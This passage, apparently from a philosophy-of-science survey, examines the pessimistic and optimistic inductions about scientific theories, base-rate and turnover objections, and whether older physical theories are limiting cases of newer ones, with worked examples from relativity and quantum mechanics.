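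In the 2022 version, Gyenis makes the historical premise harder to satisfy by applying it to each replacement separately. The premise is that whenever one theory of physics replaced another, the old theory supervened on the new one. Keeping the old theory in a textbook would not make this true. He adds that physicists still sometimes use Kepler's and Newton's astronomy, but only for practical reasons. For supervenience to fail, they would have to keep the older astronomy because it successfully makes distinctions that general relativity could not make even in principle, and he knows of no physicist who thinks it does.

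This harder version is more interesting as a claim about scientific progress, but it also needs more evidence. One has to identify each replacement, decide which theory replaced which, and check what the new theory could do without the old one. Sometimes several theories take over the work of one, and it is unclear whether to compare the old theory with each of them or with all of them together. The collective version avoids these questions, but it is only at risk when physicists abandon a theory altogether, as they did with caloric and Ptolemy's astronomy. It could still turn out false. If physicists went back to Aristotle's physics, to use Gyenis's example, they would lose distinctions that they can make today.

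## The view that the historical record supports neither induction

Gyenis's induction and the pessimistic one can both have true premises, but those premises help with prediction only if past theories are a guide to future ones. Several philosophers doubt that they are. Some think that pessimists, and often realists too, make an elementary statistical mistake. Others think that no list of theories, however long and fair, would support a general conclusion.

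### Success as a test for truth

Laudan inferred from past theories that were successful but false that success is a poor sign of truth. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, replied that a good test can produce many false positives if the thing it tests for is rare. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate this with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in a group of 1,000 has the disease, about 51 people will test positive, and only one of them will be ill.

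Success might be a test for truth of the same kind. Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 theories, that all the true ones succeed, and that 5 per cent of the false ones succeed too. If *b* is the base rate, meaning the fraction of all 1,000 theories that are true, then the fraction of *successful* theories that are true is

*b* / (*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*))

| True theories in 1,000 | True and successful | False but successful | Successful theories that are true |
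|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

The test is equally reliable in every row, and only the base rate changes. With 8 true theories in 1,000, the result is close to Laudan's guess of half a dozen successful theories that fail to refer for every one that does. Even if his guess were exactly right, testing theories by their success could still wrongly pass only one false theory in twenty. Lewis concluded that a realist can take Laudan's cases as evidence that true theories used to be scarce.

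A realist who says that true theories were scarce in the past also has to say that they are no longer scarce. Lewis thought this follows if most current theories are successful. For example, if 90 per cent of them succeed and false theories still succeed only 5 per cent of the time, then about 89 per cent must be true. But as Magnus and Callender point out, scientists accepted their current theories largely because they were successful. Nearly all the false theories among them will therefore be successful too, and the figure of 5 per cent no longer applies.

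Magnus and Callender think that the no-miracles argument fails for the same reason as the pessimistic induction. Even if a false theory is very unlikely to succeed, a successful theory may still be unlikely to be true, so realists need to know the base rate, which is the share of current theories that are true. Doctors can find out how common a disease is by waiting for symptoms or using a more expensive test, but a true theory never shows further signs of being true. If realists had some independent way to find the base rate, they would not need the no-miracles argument. Without one, they have to assume that a fair number of current theories are true, which their opponents deny. Pessimists, in turn, have to assume that true theories are as rare now as they used to be.

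This may explain why the dispute has gone on for so long. Pessimists keep listing more successful theories that turned out to be false, and realists keep raising the standard of success, but neither side can establish the base rate of true theories. But raising the standard helps realists more than Magnus and Callender allow. If 5 per cent of false theories meet the standard, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false when more than about one theory in 21 is true. If only one false theory in 1,000 meets it, a base rate of about one in 1,000 is enough. A realist with a strict standard therefore has to assume much less about the base rate, although nobody has measured the error rates either.

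Realists have also denied that they need a base rate for theories in general. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the objection works only if theories are picked at random from a population, which realists do not do. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) adds that realists defend only a small group of well-established theories. Likewise, a doctor who tests only people with a suspicious rash should ignore how common the disease is in the whole town, but still needs some idea of how common it is among people with the rash. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, doubts that any purely probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument will work.

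Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, defends the pessimists against Lewis. He argues that nobody can say which theories belong in the class of false and unsuccessful ones. It might include only proposals by eminent scientists, or everything in the journals, or more. Suppose that 10 true theories and 50 false ones have succeeded. If we also count 150 false theories that failed, then 50 of 200 false theories have succeeded, an error rate of 25 per cent. If we count 950 failures instead, the rate falls to 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. In both cases only 10 of the 60 successful theories are true, so counting more failures gives us no better reason to believe a successful theory.

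Saatsi also thinks that realists should not want Lewis's help, because they believe that success and truth go together at all times, however many bad theories people publish. He suggests that anyone who glances through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics* will find it hard to believe that most current theories are successful by a realist's standards.

His complaint about the undefined class seems right, but it is also a problem for the no-miracles argument. If we cannot say which false theories to count, we cannot say how improbable it is for a false theory to succeed. Saatsi more or less accepts this, saying that the debate would become "nonsensical twiddling of probabilities" if everyone insisted on treating it as statistics. He would prefer realists to dispute Laudan's cases one by one, as selective realists do.

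### Turnover in a few fields

In 2002 the philosopher Marc Lange described another mistake, which he called the turnover fallacy. Imagine that science has ten fields, each with one accepted theory at a time. Nine fields have always had the same theory, and the tenth is now on its 31st. Scientists have therefore accepted 40 theories and discarded 30 of them, or 75 per cent. This record gives us reason to expect only that the tenth field will soon change its theory again, but anyone who projects the percentage onto the present will expect most of the ten current theories to be discarded.

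The total would be the same if each of the ten fields had changed its theory three times, and then it would be reasonable to worry about all of them. A list of discarded theories does not show which of these histories we have had. Lange therefore thought that pessimists need a different premise, quoted by Saatsi, that at most past moments, most of the theories scientists accepted at that moment were false. If the nine stable theories are true, this premise is false in the first history, because nine out of ten accepted theories were true at every moment.

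A pessimist might answer that fundamental physics is the unstable field and that it matters more than the others. But it is hard to say which theories are fundamental. Magnus and Callender note that thermodynamics might have seemed fundamental when people thought heat was a fluid, and again to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought that everything consists of energy, but it no longer does. They warn that restricting the induction to fundamental theories could leave it with no instances.

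Saatsi himself answers that Laudan's conclusion does not imply anything about when, or even whether, scientists will replace a theory. A theory can be false for centuries without anyone finding out. If most successful theories have been false, and success is the only evidence we have that a theory is true, then we should doubt the nine stable theories as well. To defend them, a realist would have to argue that a theory's success and long life together are a sign of truth, and Saatsi knew of no developed argument for this.

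This answer protects Laudan's argument but does not help us predict the fate of present theories. It also implies that a theory that has survived for a century is no more secure than one adopted last year, which is hard to accept if scientists have spent the century testing it. But a theory can also survive because nobody has tested it much, so we need to know how much scientists have tested it.

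### Weighting the past by the amount of work

In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach measures scientific work by the number of journal articles. Scientists published about 2 million articles between 1600 and 1900, another million by 1915, and between 60 and 80 million in all by 2010. From these figures he estimates that pessimists take their examples from the first 5 per cent of all scientific work, done before 1915. Even the theories of light stopped changing before the 1930s.

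Fahrbach then redraws the history of science so that equal lengths of the timeline stand for equal amounts of work instead of equal numbers of years. On an ordinary timeline, changes in the theory of light are spread over more than two centuries, so another change soon would not be surprising. On the new timeline, the changes are clustered at the beginning, and a long period of stability follows. He thinks the new timeline is the right one for predicting the future, because more work usually means more evidence and harder tests.

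The stable theories Fahrbach lists include the theory of evolution, the conservation of mass-energy, and the claim that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases. Scientists have given up other theories in recent decades, so his argument depends on which theories count as the best. He admits that he has no precise definition, but answers that the vagueness does little harm, since the theories that replaced the ones on Laudan's list have nearly all been stable for decades, and nobody chose them for being stable. His own examples are a less convincing sample because he uses "theory" very broadly, to include claims pessimists don't have in mind, such as "there are billions of galaxies".

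Brad Wray's objection, that scientists of earlier periods could have argued in the same way, follows from the mathematics of exponential growth. If the amount of work doubles every *d* years, then the share of all work up to a given date that falls in the last *t* years before it is

1 − 1/2ⁿ, where *n* = *t*/*d*

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, the last 80 years contain 1 − 1/2⁴, or about 94 per cent, of all the work so far. This share does not depend on the date, so it is the same in 1890 as in 2010. A physicist in 1890 could have said that the ether theory of light had been dominant for about 60 years and that 1 − 1/2³, or 88 per cent, of all scientific work had been done in those years, but physicists gave up the ether a few decades later.

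Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls the growth argument a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege, meaning that it rests on an unsupported assumption that today's scientists are in a better position than their predecessors. Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, tries to establish this by arguing that our best theories have far more predictive success than any refuted theory ever had. Quantum electrodynamics, for instance, predicts the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. This argument is better than the argument from shares because it concerns the amount and quality of the evidence. But physicists in 1890 also had much better evidence than their predecessors, and they were still wrong about the ether. To answer Wray fully, a realist would need a reason to think that the evidence for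 a theory has now passed a level at which radical mistakes are unlikely.

In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Roush argues that the burden of proof is on pessimists to show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own, and that they have not done so. It is hard to say whether she is right about the burden of proof without looking at particular theories, because methods and evidence have changed much more in some fields than in others.

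### Random samples of theories

Moti Mizrahi blamed the pessimists' results on how they choose their cases. Norton (2026) reports several of Mizrahi's random samples in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*. Scientists had abandoned only 15 per cent of the theories in one sample and 12.5 per cent of the 40 laws in another. In 2016 Mizrahi drew another 40 items from an inventory of things that scientists had called a theory, an entity or a posit, and the results again favoured optimism.

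The samples are small. In the sample of theories, the 15 per cent figure comes from 6 theories out of 40, and by the usual statistical methods the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent. Even 29 per cent is far below the six in seven that Laudan guessed. However, Mizrahi and Laudan were counting different things. Laudan meant highly successful theories about unobservable things, while an inventory of laws can include simple regularities in what people observe, which pessimists never expected to be rejected. Scientists may also tend to stop calling something a law once they have rejected it, which would leave it out of the inventory.

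Better samples would not remove a problem that Magnus and Callender explain with two urns. Someone pours half the balls from one urn into another, and you may draw only from the second. However many balls you draw at random, you learn about the first urn only if both have the same mixture of colours. The second urn stands for past theories and the first for present ones, and the two sides disagree about whether both contain the same mixture of true and false theories.

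Fahrbach gives an example in which everyone accepts the numbers but still cannot tell what to predict. Suppose that a third of all scientific fields have changed their theory once, and the rest never have. This might suggest that some of the other fields also have unstable theories whose faults have not shown up yet. But it might also suggest that most fields have found the truth, and that some of the fields that changed have now found it too. On the first view we should expect more than a third of present theories to be replaced, and on the second view fewer. Which view we should take depends on what else we believe about the fields.

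### Facts that license an induction

The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks that all inductive reasoning depends on background beliefs of this kind. According to his material theory of induction, there is no general rule for when we may reason from "some" to "all", and each induction must be justified by a fact about its subject. For example, a chemist who finds that a pure sample of bismuth melts at 271°C can infer that other pure samples will melt at the same temperature, because samples of a chemical element are alike in such respects. The same kind of inference about wax would be unsafe, since "wax" refers to many different mixtures.

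The pessimistic induction then needs some fact about scientific theories that makes the failure of caloric evidence that quantum mechanics will fail too. In *Historical Inductions Meet the Material Theory*, Shech (2019) looked for such a fact and rejected both the pessimistic induction and Kyle Stanford's argument from theories nobody has thought of. According to Norton, Shech considered whether scientists in all periods have used the same methods, had the same traits, or given the same kinds of explanation, and found too much variety in each to support an inference from one period or field to another.

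Shech allows local versions of the pessimistic induction, for example about some medical studies. Fahrbach describes a review of 49 highly cited studies, each claiming that some treatment worked. Later studies, which were at least as large and had similar or better controls, contradicted 16 per cent of them and found weaker effects for another 16 per cent. Clinical trials resemble one another in design and in their typical sources of error, so it is reasonable to expect that a good number of today's trials will not hold up either. The theory of crystalline spheres and general relativity have no comparable similarities.

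Pessimists could reply that variety sometimes makes an induction stronger. If theories that differ greatly in subject and method kept failing, this would suggest a general cause, such as the limits of human imagination. Pessimists could also question the material theory itself. In *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, Peden (2021) discusses Richard Dawid's claim that some inductions are reasonable even though no local fact seems to license them. If Dawid is right, the failure to find a licensing fact does not show that the pessimists' induction is unreasonable. It would still be fair to ask pessimists why they expect such different theories all to fail.

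Norton argues that the pessimistic induction also ignores the evidence for present theories, which he regards as probably its most serious fault. Cosmologists believe in the big bang because galaxies are moving apart and a faint background of microwaves fills the sky. The fate of phlogiston has no bearing on either observation. Norton thinks it would be absurd to tell a modern astronomer that Ptolemy's error about the Earth is a reason to stop believing that the planets go round the sun. He says past failures are at most a reason for caution when we assess the main evidence.

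A pessimist can object that the evidence for Newton's theory in 1800 was also excellent, but his account of gravity was wrong. We might therefore use the track record to judge how far to trust evidence of that quality. This use seems legitimate and compatible with what Norton says about caution. But pessimists would then have to compare the evidence for a present theory with the evidence for past ones, rather than just count failures.

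Norton also argues that the pessimistic induction undermines itself. If we cannot trust the inductions scientists make from evidence even in our best science, we have less reason to trust the pessimist's much weaker induction about theories. This objection is effective against pessimists who doubt all inductive reasoning, but less so against Laudan, who doubted only the step from correct predictions to truth about things nobody can observe. Someone can reject that step and still generalise from past cases to future ones.

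Norton's slogan against Stanford is "Fallibility is not failure." *Small-r realism* (Norton 2026) gives an example from life expectancy. An average 20-year-old in the United States will live another 20,319 days. If she infers every morning that she will not die that day, she will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. We know in advance that one of these inferences will fail, but this gives her no reason to expect that today's will. The example works because failures are rare. If Laudan's guess were right, they would be common among successful theories, so the comparison relies on claims about the historical record that pessimists dispute.

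### One theory at a time

Even if the historical record supports no general verdict, we can still ask whether atoms exist. Magnus and Callender distinguish wholesale arguments, which cover all or most mature science, from retail arguments about particular things such as neutrinos. They want philosophers to give up the wholesale arguments. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of Brownian motion and Perrin's experiments, not because of an argument that most theories about atoms turn out to be true.

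Retail arguments can involve base rates too, but scientists can often find out what those rates are. When physicists were looking for the W particle, which carries one of the forces inside atomic nuclei, other processes could have produced events that looked the same. The physicists could calculate how often this would happen from well-tested theories of those processes. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how often false theories succeed.

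Norton divides the work in a similar way. Philosophers can defend the general claim that evidence is able to support conclusions about unobservable things, but whether it does so in a particular case is a question for the science concerned. The same goes for how literally to take a theory. When a kilogram of water boils at 100°C, it absorbs about 2,256.5 kilojoules of heat, and dividing by the absolute temperature gives the increase in its entropy:

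2,256.5 / 373.15 ≈ 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin

Physicists have known how to calculate entropy since the nineteenth century, and the results are as secure as any in thermodynamics. But they still disagree about whether entropy is a physical property like energy, a measure of disorder or information, or only a useful tool. We could not decide among these views by following a general rule to take successful theories literally.

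Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, thinks that a purely retail approach avoids the philosophical question. Perrin's reasoning may persuade us that there are atoms, but a sceptic about unobservable things will ask why we should trust that kind of reasoning. Any answer will probably apply to other cases as well. Magnus and Callender accept that good retail arguments may have something in common, but they expect it to be too complicated to be much use. But Saatsi's point does not revive the induction over past theories, because an account of why Perrin's reasoning was good need not involve counting theories.

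### Whether optimists face the same objections

The base-rate objection applies directly to realists who infer the truth of present theories from their success, but not to Gyenis, because his optimistic induction makes no claim about how many theories are true. He still has the same two-urn problem as the pessimists, because he needs future changes of theory to resemble past ones. His argument may also commit a version of the turnover fallacy. His best examples, the changes from Ptolemy to Kepler, Newton and Einstein, all come from astronomy, and astronomers could have kept every distinction while scientists in other fields lost theirs.

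These examples are also as old as Laudan's. Even the latest dates from 1915, so on Fahrbach's count they belong to roughly the first 5 per cent of scientific work. If the past is weighted in his way, both inductions have very few recent changes of theory to generalise from. Nola's optimism about entities fares better, because physicists have continued to believe in electrons throughout nearly all the scientific work ever done.

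The complaint about ignoring present evidence applies much less to optimists. A pessimist asks physicists to discount their evidence, but an optimist who expects them to go on distinguishing eight planets from nine agrees with that evidence. Norton makes a related complaint about selective realists, who say in advance which parts of a theory deserve belief. They may choose parts with weak evidence and leave out others with strong evidence, and structural realists and entity realists make conflicting choices. Norton would instead judge each claim by the evidence for it.

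An optimist also has to choose a feature of theories that we can reasonably project. Hetzroni has recently proposed a standard for methods of constructing theories, which may help here too. The success of theories that scientists constructed in past leap years is no evidence about the theories they will construct in 2028. He therefore requires at least that the feature demonstrably contributed to the theories' success. The feature has to connect the theories with evidence or with how things are. Purely formal or conceptual similarities are not enough, because a theory's success also depends on the world.

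His main example is the spread of differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time, from physics to biology and economics. Someone who thinks these equations succeeded in physics because they are a persuasive way of talking cannot tell where they will work next, but anyone who thinks they succeeded because a physical system's present state causes its next can expect them to work wherever quantities affect one another's rates of change. Predator and prey numbers are a good example of such quantities, though other populations may need a different kind of model.

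By this standard, the ability to tell situations apart by measurement is a better feature to project than survival on a list of "theories", because it is a relation between a theory and the world. But the standard is only a minimum, and under the material theory the projection would still need a fact to license it. Gyenis at least offers a candidate for this, in statistical procedures that do not depend on which entities or laws a theory describes.

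## Whether old theories are limiting cases of new ones

The usual reason for thinking that general relativity inherits the successes of Newton's theory is that Newton's theory is a limiting case of it. An older theory is a limiting case of a newer one if the newer one gives approximately the same results when some quantity is very small or very large. Such a limit gives optimists more than a record that the old results survived, because it shows when those results hold and how accurate they are.

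### Post's principle and seven kinds of retention

The philosopher of physics Heinz Post made an unusually bold claim about limits in 1971. His general correspondence principle says that an acceptable new theory must "degenerate" into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the predecessor well. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, expresses the idea as a formula. If *S*₀ is the well-confirmed part of the old theory and *L* is the new one, then

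*S*₀ = *T*(*L* | *Q*)

where *Q* is a condition that restricts the new theory and *T* translates its vocabulary into the old one. For Newtonian mechanics and special relativity, *Q* might be that everything moves much more slowly than light.

Post meant the principle both to describe the last 300 years of physics and chemistry and to guide scientists, who should put theories that break it in the "wastepaper basket". One of his favourite examples was the periodic table. Quantum mechanics changed what chemists believe about atoms but left the ordering of the elements as it was, and Post expected that ordering to survive any future revolution.

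Hartmann notices a weakness in this. Post admitted that the successful part of an old theory can look smaller in light of the new theory. If physicists use the new theory to decide what the old one got right, the new theory can hardly fail to recover it. To test the principle fairly, a historian would have to identify *S*₀ from the evidence available before the change.

Post was asking for only one of several things that a successor might retain. Laudan found seven in the writings of philosophers:

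- the whole old theory, as a logical consequence of the new one (William Whewell)
- the old theory's true consequences (Popper)
- its confirmed parts (Post and Noretta Koertge)
- its theoretical laws and mechanisms (Boyd, Ernan McMullin and Putnam)
- the old theory as a limiting case (John Watkins, Putnam and Krajewski)
- its success, which the new theory should explain (Wilfrid Sellars)
- the reference of its central terms (Putnam and Boyd)

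Whewell's version is too strong for most of the cases in dispute. General relativity contradicts Newton's theory about Mercury, and a consistent theory cannot entail what it contradicts. Popper's version seems more reasonable, since under it the new theory can drop the old one's mistakes and need only keep what was true.

### Why a successor cannot keep every truth

Laudan used results by the philosopher David Miller to argue that Popper's version is impossible too. Suppose that the old theory entails some statement *p* and the new theory entails not-*p*. Let *r* be any truth that the new theory does not entail, and consider the statement "*p* or *r*":

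- It is true, because *r* is true.
- The old theory entails it, because the old theory entails *p*.
- The new theory does not entail it. If it did, it would also entail *r*, because it rules out *p*.

So the old theory has a true consequence that the new one lacks. For example, Newtonian physics implies that a perfect clock flown round the world will agree with one left at home, while relativity implies that it generally won't. The statement "Either the two clocks will agree or Neptune has a moon" is true because Neptune has a moon. It follows from Newtonian physics but not from relativity, which doesn't imply that Neptune has a moon.

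The same reasoning shows that a successor cannot both keep all the old theory's true consequences and correct its errors, because correcting an error means entailing not-*p* where the old theory entailed *p*. Laudan concluded that no definition of progress as wholesale retention can succeed, even one that requires keeping only the observed or confirmed consequences.

However, losing the statement about clocks and Neptune would not matter to astronomers. A realist can instead ask that the new theory answer particular questions, such as where Jupiter will be on a given night, at least as well as the old one did. The proof does not rule this out, but the realist then has to say which questions matter.

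A related proof is a problem for Newton-Smith's view that later theories contain more truth than earlier ones without containing more falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* explains it for two false theories. Let *a* be a truth that only the later theory entails, and let *f* be any falsehood that the later theory entails. Then the later theory also entails "*a* and *f*", which is false. The earlier theory does not entail "*a* and *f*", because it does not entail *a*. A false theory therefore cannot gain truths without gaining falsehoods. Comparing Einstein's figures for the planets with Newton's, as physicists do when they take a limit, captures the sense in which Einstein's are better, which counting consequences does not.

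### Laudan's conditions for a limiting case

Physicists and philosophers describe limits in opposite directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Thomas Nickles noticed that philosophers say the old theory reduces to the new one, while physicists say that the new theory reduces to the old one in some limit. Laudan set two conditions for one theory to be a limiting case of another:

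- The new theory assigns a value to every variable, observable or theoretical, to which the old theory assigned one.
- The new values are the same as the old ones, or very close, under some initial and boundary conditions that the new theory allows.

Laudan inferred that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if every entity in the old theory also exists according to the new one. This rules out the ether theories as limiting cases of relativity, which has no ether whose density could be specified. Some of their equations survive, as Fresnel's did, but he insisted that deriving some of a theory's laws is not enough to make the whole theory a limiting case.

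Post's principle is less strict, since it covers only what tests had confirmed. Simon Saunders, who defended Post in *To What Physics Corresponds* (1993), pointed out that nobody ever produced a satisfactory mechanical model of the ether. Relativity therefore had no successful account of the ether's inner structure to recover. Laudan's conditions are reasonable for a realist who believed everything in the old theory, but too strict for someone who believed only the well-supported parts.

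His second condition poses a problem for a common textbook derivation of Newtonian mechanics from special relativity, which lets the speed of light, *c*, go to infinity. In special relativity *c* is a constant, so the derivation's assumption contradicts the theory. Laudan conceded in a footnote that most such derivations can avoid this by letting the speed of the body, *v*, go to zero instead.

Batterman (2016), in *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics*, prefers to let (*v*/*c*)² go to zero, because this ratio does not depend on the units of speed. The textbook derivation gives the right answer because the comparison depends only on the ratio, and making *c* enormous is a convenient way of making *v*/*c* tiny.

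### Kinetic energy

For a body of mass *m*, Newtonian mechanics gives the kinetic energy as ½*mv*². Special relativity gives

*K* = *mc*² (1/√(1 − *β*²) − 1), where *β* = *v*/*c*

Expanding the square root in powers of *β* turns this into

*K* = ½*mv*² (1 + ¾*β*² + ⅝*β*⁴ + …)

The Newtonian formula is the first term, and the other terms in the brackets give its relative error. The Earth orbits the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so *β* is about 10⁻⁴ and the correction is ¾ × 10⁻⁸, or 7.5 parts in a billion. At 0.8 of the speed of light, the square root is 0.6, so the true kinetic energy is (1/0.6 − 1)*mc*² ≈ 0.67*mc*². The Newtonian figure is 0.32*mc*², less than half as much.

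| Speed | True kinetic energy divided by the Newtonian figure |
|---|---|
| The Earth in its orbit | 1.0000000075 |
| 0.1 *c* | 1.008 |
| 0.5 *c* | 1.24 |
| 0.8 *c* | 2.08 |
| 0.99 *c* | 12.4 |

Here the limit recovers both the numbers and the form of the equation, but Saunders warned against assuming that every case is this easy. Even when two theories agree in the limit, physicists still need error estimates like the one above to learn how quickly the solutions of the theories' equations converge, and for which forces. These estimates are often much harder to find for interacting bodies.

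The recovery is also less complete than the table suggests. Relativity assigns a body at rest the energy *mc*², and this formula stays the same at low speeds rather than reducing to a classical equation. Post can accept this addition, because he required only that the new theory recover the old one.

Mass is a more awkward case because in Newtonian mechanics a body's mass does not depend on its speed, and the total mass of an isolated system never changes, but in relativity these properties belong to different quantities. Rest mass is independent of speed, while total relativistic mass is conserved. The philosopher Hartry Field asked in 1973 which of the two Newton's word "mass" referred to and concluded that there is no good answer. At the Earth's orbital speed they differ by only about five parts in a billion, so the limit gives the right number for mass but does not settle what the word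 referred to.

Low speeds are not even enough to recover everything that Newton believed about time. In relativity, two observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now, by an amount close to *vx*/*c*² for events at a distance *x*. For someone strolling at one metre per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, the disagreement with someone standing still is

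(3.3 × 10⁻⁹) × 2.5 million years ≈ 3 days

Newton's view that everyone shares the same present is therefore a good approximation only when both distances and speeds are limited. Nobody had tested this view over larger distances, so its failure there overturned no confirmed prediction, but Newtonian physicists had considered it one of the most certain parts of mechanics.

### Newton's gravity in weak fields

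To recover Newton's theory of gravity from general relativity, physicists assume that bodies move slowly and that gravity is weak. They measure its strength by the Newtonian potential *φ*, which is −*GM*/*r* at a distance *r* from a mass *M*. Gravity counts as weak where |*φ*|/*c*² is far below 1, and at the Earth's distance from the sun this ratio is about 10⁻⁸.

According to general relativity, a freely falling body takes the path along which its own clock records the most time, at least over short stretches. In a weak and steady field, while distant clocks record a short time d*t*, the body's clock records approximately

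d*τ* = (1 + *φ*/*c*² − *v*²/2*c*²) d*t*

The 1 contributes the same amount for every path between the same two events. The path with the most recorded time is therefore the one that makes the total of ½*v*² − *φ* as small as possible. Physicists had used this rule for Newtonian motion since the eighteenth century, and for a single mass it gives

acceleration = *GM*/*r*², towards the mass

which is Newton's inverse-square law. Einstein's equation for how matter curves space and time similarly turns into the Newtonian equation for *φ*, provided that the matter moves slowly and is under fairly low pressure.

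Newton's theory closely approximates general relativity only when gravity is weak *and* motion is slow. Starlight that grazes the sun meets the first condition, since *φ*/*c*² there is only about two parts in a million, but it moves too fast to meet the second. Newton's theory, applied to particles moving at the speed of light, predicts that the sun will bend their path by 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity predicts 1.75, which is what astronomers measure. Small errors can also add up over time, as they do in Mercury's orbit.

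Two theories can give the same result even where one does not approximate the other. In 1783 the English clergyman John Michell used Newton's theory to work out when a star would pull back its own light, and his reasoning gives a radius of 2*GM*/*c*². General relativity gives the same radius for a black hole that does not rotate, although gravity there is too strong, and light too fast, for Newton's theory to be a good approximation. No approximation connects the two calculations, so the agreement looks like a coincidence, and an optimist should not count it as a case of recovery.

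The limit recovers planetary motions and the equation for the potential, but not the force, since no gravitational force acts on a falling planet in Einstein's theory. By Laudan's first condition, Newton's theory would then not be a limiting case. However, the French mathematician Élie Cartan showed in the 1920s how to rewrite Newton's theory without a gravitational force, so that gravity is curvature in that theory too. General relativity recovers this version much more completely. A pessimist can fairly reply that nobody in 1850 believed Cartan's version, so it does not show that physicists of that time were right about what exists.

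### Quantum mechanics and Planck's constant

Post found one exception to his principle, quantum mechanics. He kept the principle and attributed the exception to quantum mechanics being incomplete. Many textbooks, by contrast, say that classical mechanics follows from quantum mechanics when Planck's constant goes to zero.

Planck's constant is no more adjustable than the speed of light, but the same repair is available. Let *ħ* be Planck's constant divided by 2π, and compare it with a body's mass times its speed times the distance it covers. For a one-gram ball that rolls one centimetre in a second, *ħ* is smaller by a factor of about 10²⁷. A theorem that the physicist Paul Ehrenfest proved in 1927 shows how this helps. If ⟨*x*⟩ is the average position and *F* is the force, then

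*m* d²⟨*x*⟩/d*t*² = ⟨*F*(*x*)⟩

This is almost Newton's second law, except that the right-hand side is the average force rather than the force at the average position. The two are nearly equal if the range of likely positions is small. With no forces acting, a range that starts at about a nanometre takes about 600,000 years to grow by 40 per cent for the one-gram ball, but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for an electron.

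So far this resembles the limit of low speeds. But there is more than one way to approach the classical theory, and Liboff (1984), in *The correspondence principle revisited*, points out that they do not always agree. Bohr's correspondence principle is usually stated for large quantum numbers, the whole numbers that label a system's energy levels. Liboff's counterexamples include a rigid rotator, such as a spinning molecule that cannot stretch. Its energy levels are

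*E* = *ħ*²*l*(*l* + 1)/2*I*, with *l* = 0, 1, 2, …

where *I* measures how hard it is to set spinning. When the rotator drops from level *l* to the next one down, it emits light of frequency *ħl*/2π*I*. Neighbouring frequencies are therefore always *ħ*/2π*I* apart, however large *l* becomes. For carbon monoxide the gap is about 115 billion cycles per second. A classical rotator can spin at any frequency, so a large *l* does not turn the separate lines into a classical spectrum, although the gaps do become small compared with the frequencies themselves. Letting *ħ* go to zero would close them.

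Closing the gaps still does not give a classical world, as one of Einstein's examples shows. A ball bounces back and forth between two walls a distance *D* apart. In a quantum state with a definite energy, the probability of finding the ball near a point *x* is proportional to

sin²(*n*π*x*/*D*)

where *n* is a whole number. As *ħ* gets smaller with the ball's speed fixed, *n* grows and the probability forms ever narrower stripes. At a typical point it never settles down to a limit. If we average over a short stretch of the path, the stripes disappear and every stretch of the same length is equally likely. That is also what we would find by looking at a classical bouncing ball at random moments. The limit therefore recovers the statistics of many bouncing balls, but not the motion of a single ball, because nothing in this state changes position.

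In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles always have positions, but in this state the ball stands still between the walls. Einstein thought this counted against the theory. Hartmann reports Arthur Fine's answer that Bohm's theory does recover what an experimenter should observe when measuring the ball's motion. Hartmann calls this observational correspondence and considers it weaker than what Post demanded.

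Batterman calls limits like this one singular. In a regular limit, such as the low-speed limit, the new theory's solutions smoothly approach those of the old one. In *Theories between theories* (1995), he argues that quantum mechanics and classical mechanics are so awkwardly related that a third theory, semiclassical mechanics, describes the region between them. Andrew (2012), in *Emergence and singular limits*, objects that a singular limit does not by itself show that the deeper theory fails to explain something. The bouncing ball supports Andrew's objection to some extent, since averaging over the stripes explains the classical statistics using only quantum mechanics.

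We still need to explain why we find each ball in one place. Quantum mechanics allows superpositions, states in which a ball is neither definitely on the left nor definitely on the right, and making *ħ* relatively small does not remove them. Physicists address this by appealing to decoherence. Air molecules and light that bounce off the ball carry away information about its position, which very quickly makes the interference between "left" and "right" impossible to detect in practice. The probabilities then behave like ordinary ones, but decoherence does not select one of the two outcomes, and physicists still disagree about whether anything does.

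Nancy Cartwright responded more radically by denying that quantum and classical mechanics cover the same phenomena, in which case Post's principle would not apply to them. Few physicists accept this, since they expect quantum mechanics to cover balls and planets too. In *Theory Reduction in Physics*, Rosaler (2013) proposes comparing individual models of the two theories instead of looking for one limit that connects the theories as wholes. This approach fits the evidence better, because quantum mechanics recovers Newton's equation and its numerical results extremely well for a heavy body with a narrow range of positions. But no known limit accounts for a world in which every body always has a definite position and speed.

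### Heat and fluids from moving particles

In thermodynamics, the relevant limit is a large number of particles, *N*. The pressure of a gas on a wall comes from molecules hitting it at random, so it fluctuates by a fraction of roughly 1/√*N*. For 10²² molecules this is one part in 10¹¹, far too small to notice. Boiling is a little less simple, because in the usual statistical models a phase change is perfectly sudden only with infinitely many particles. A kettle contains a finite number, so its water should change very steeply but not quite suddenly, and "infinite" can be read here as "very large", as it can with the speed of light.

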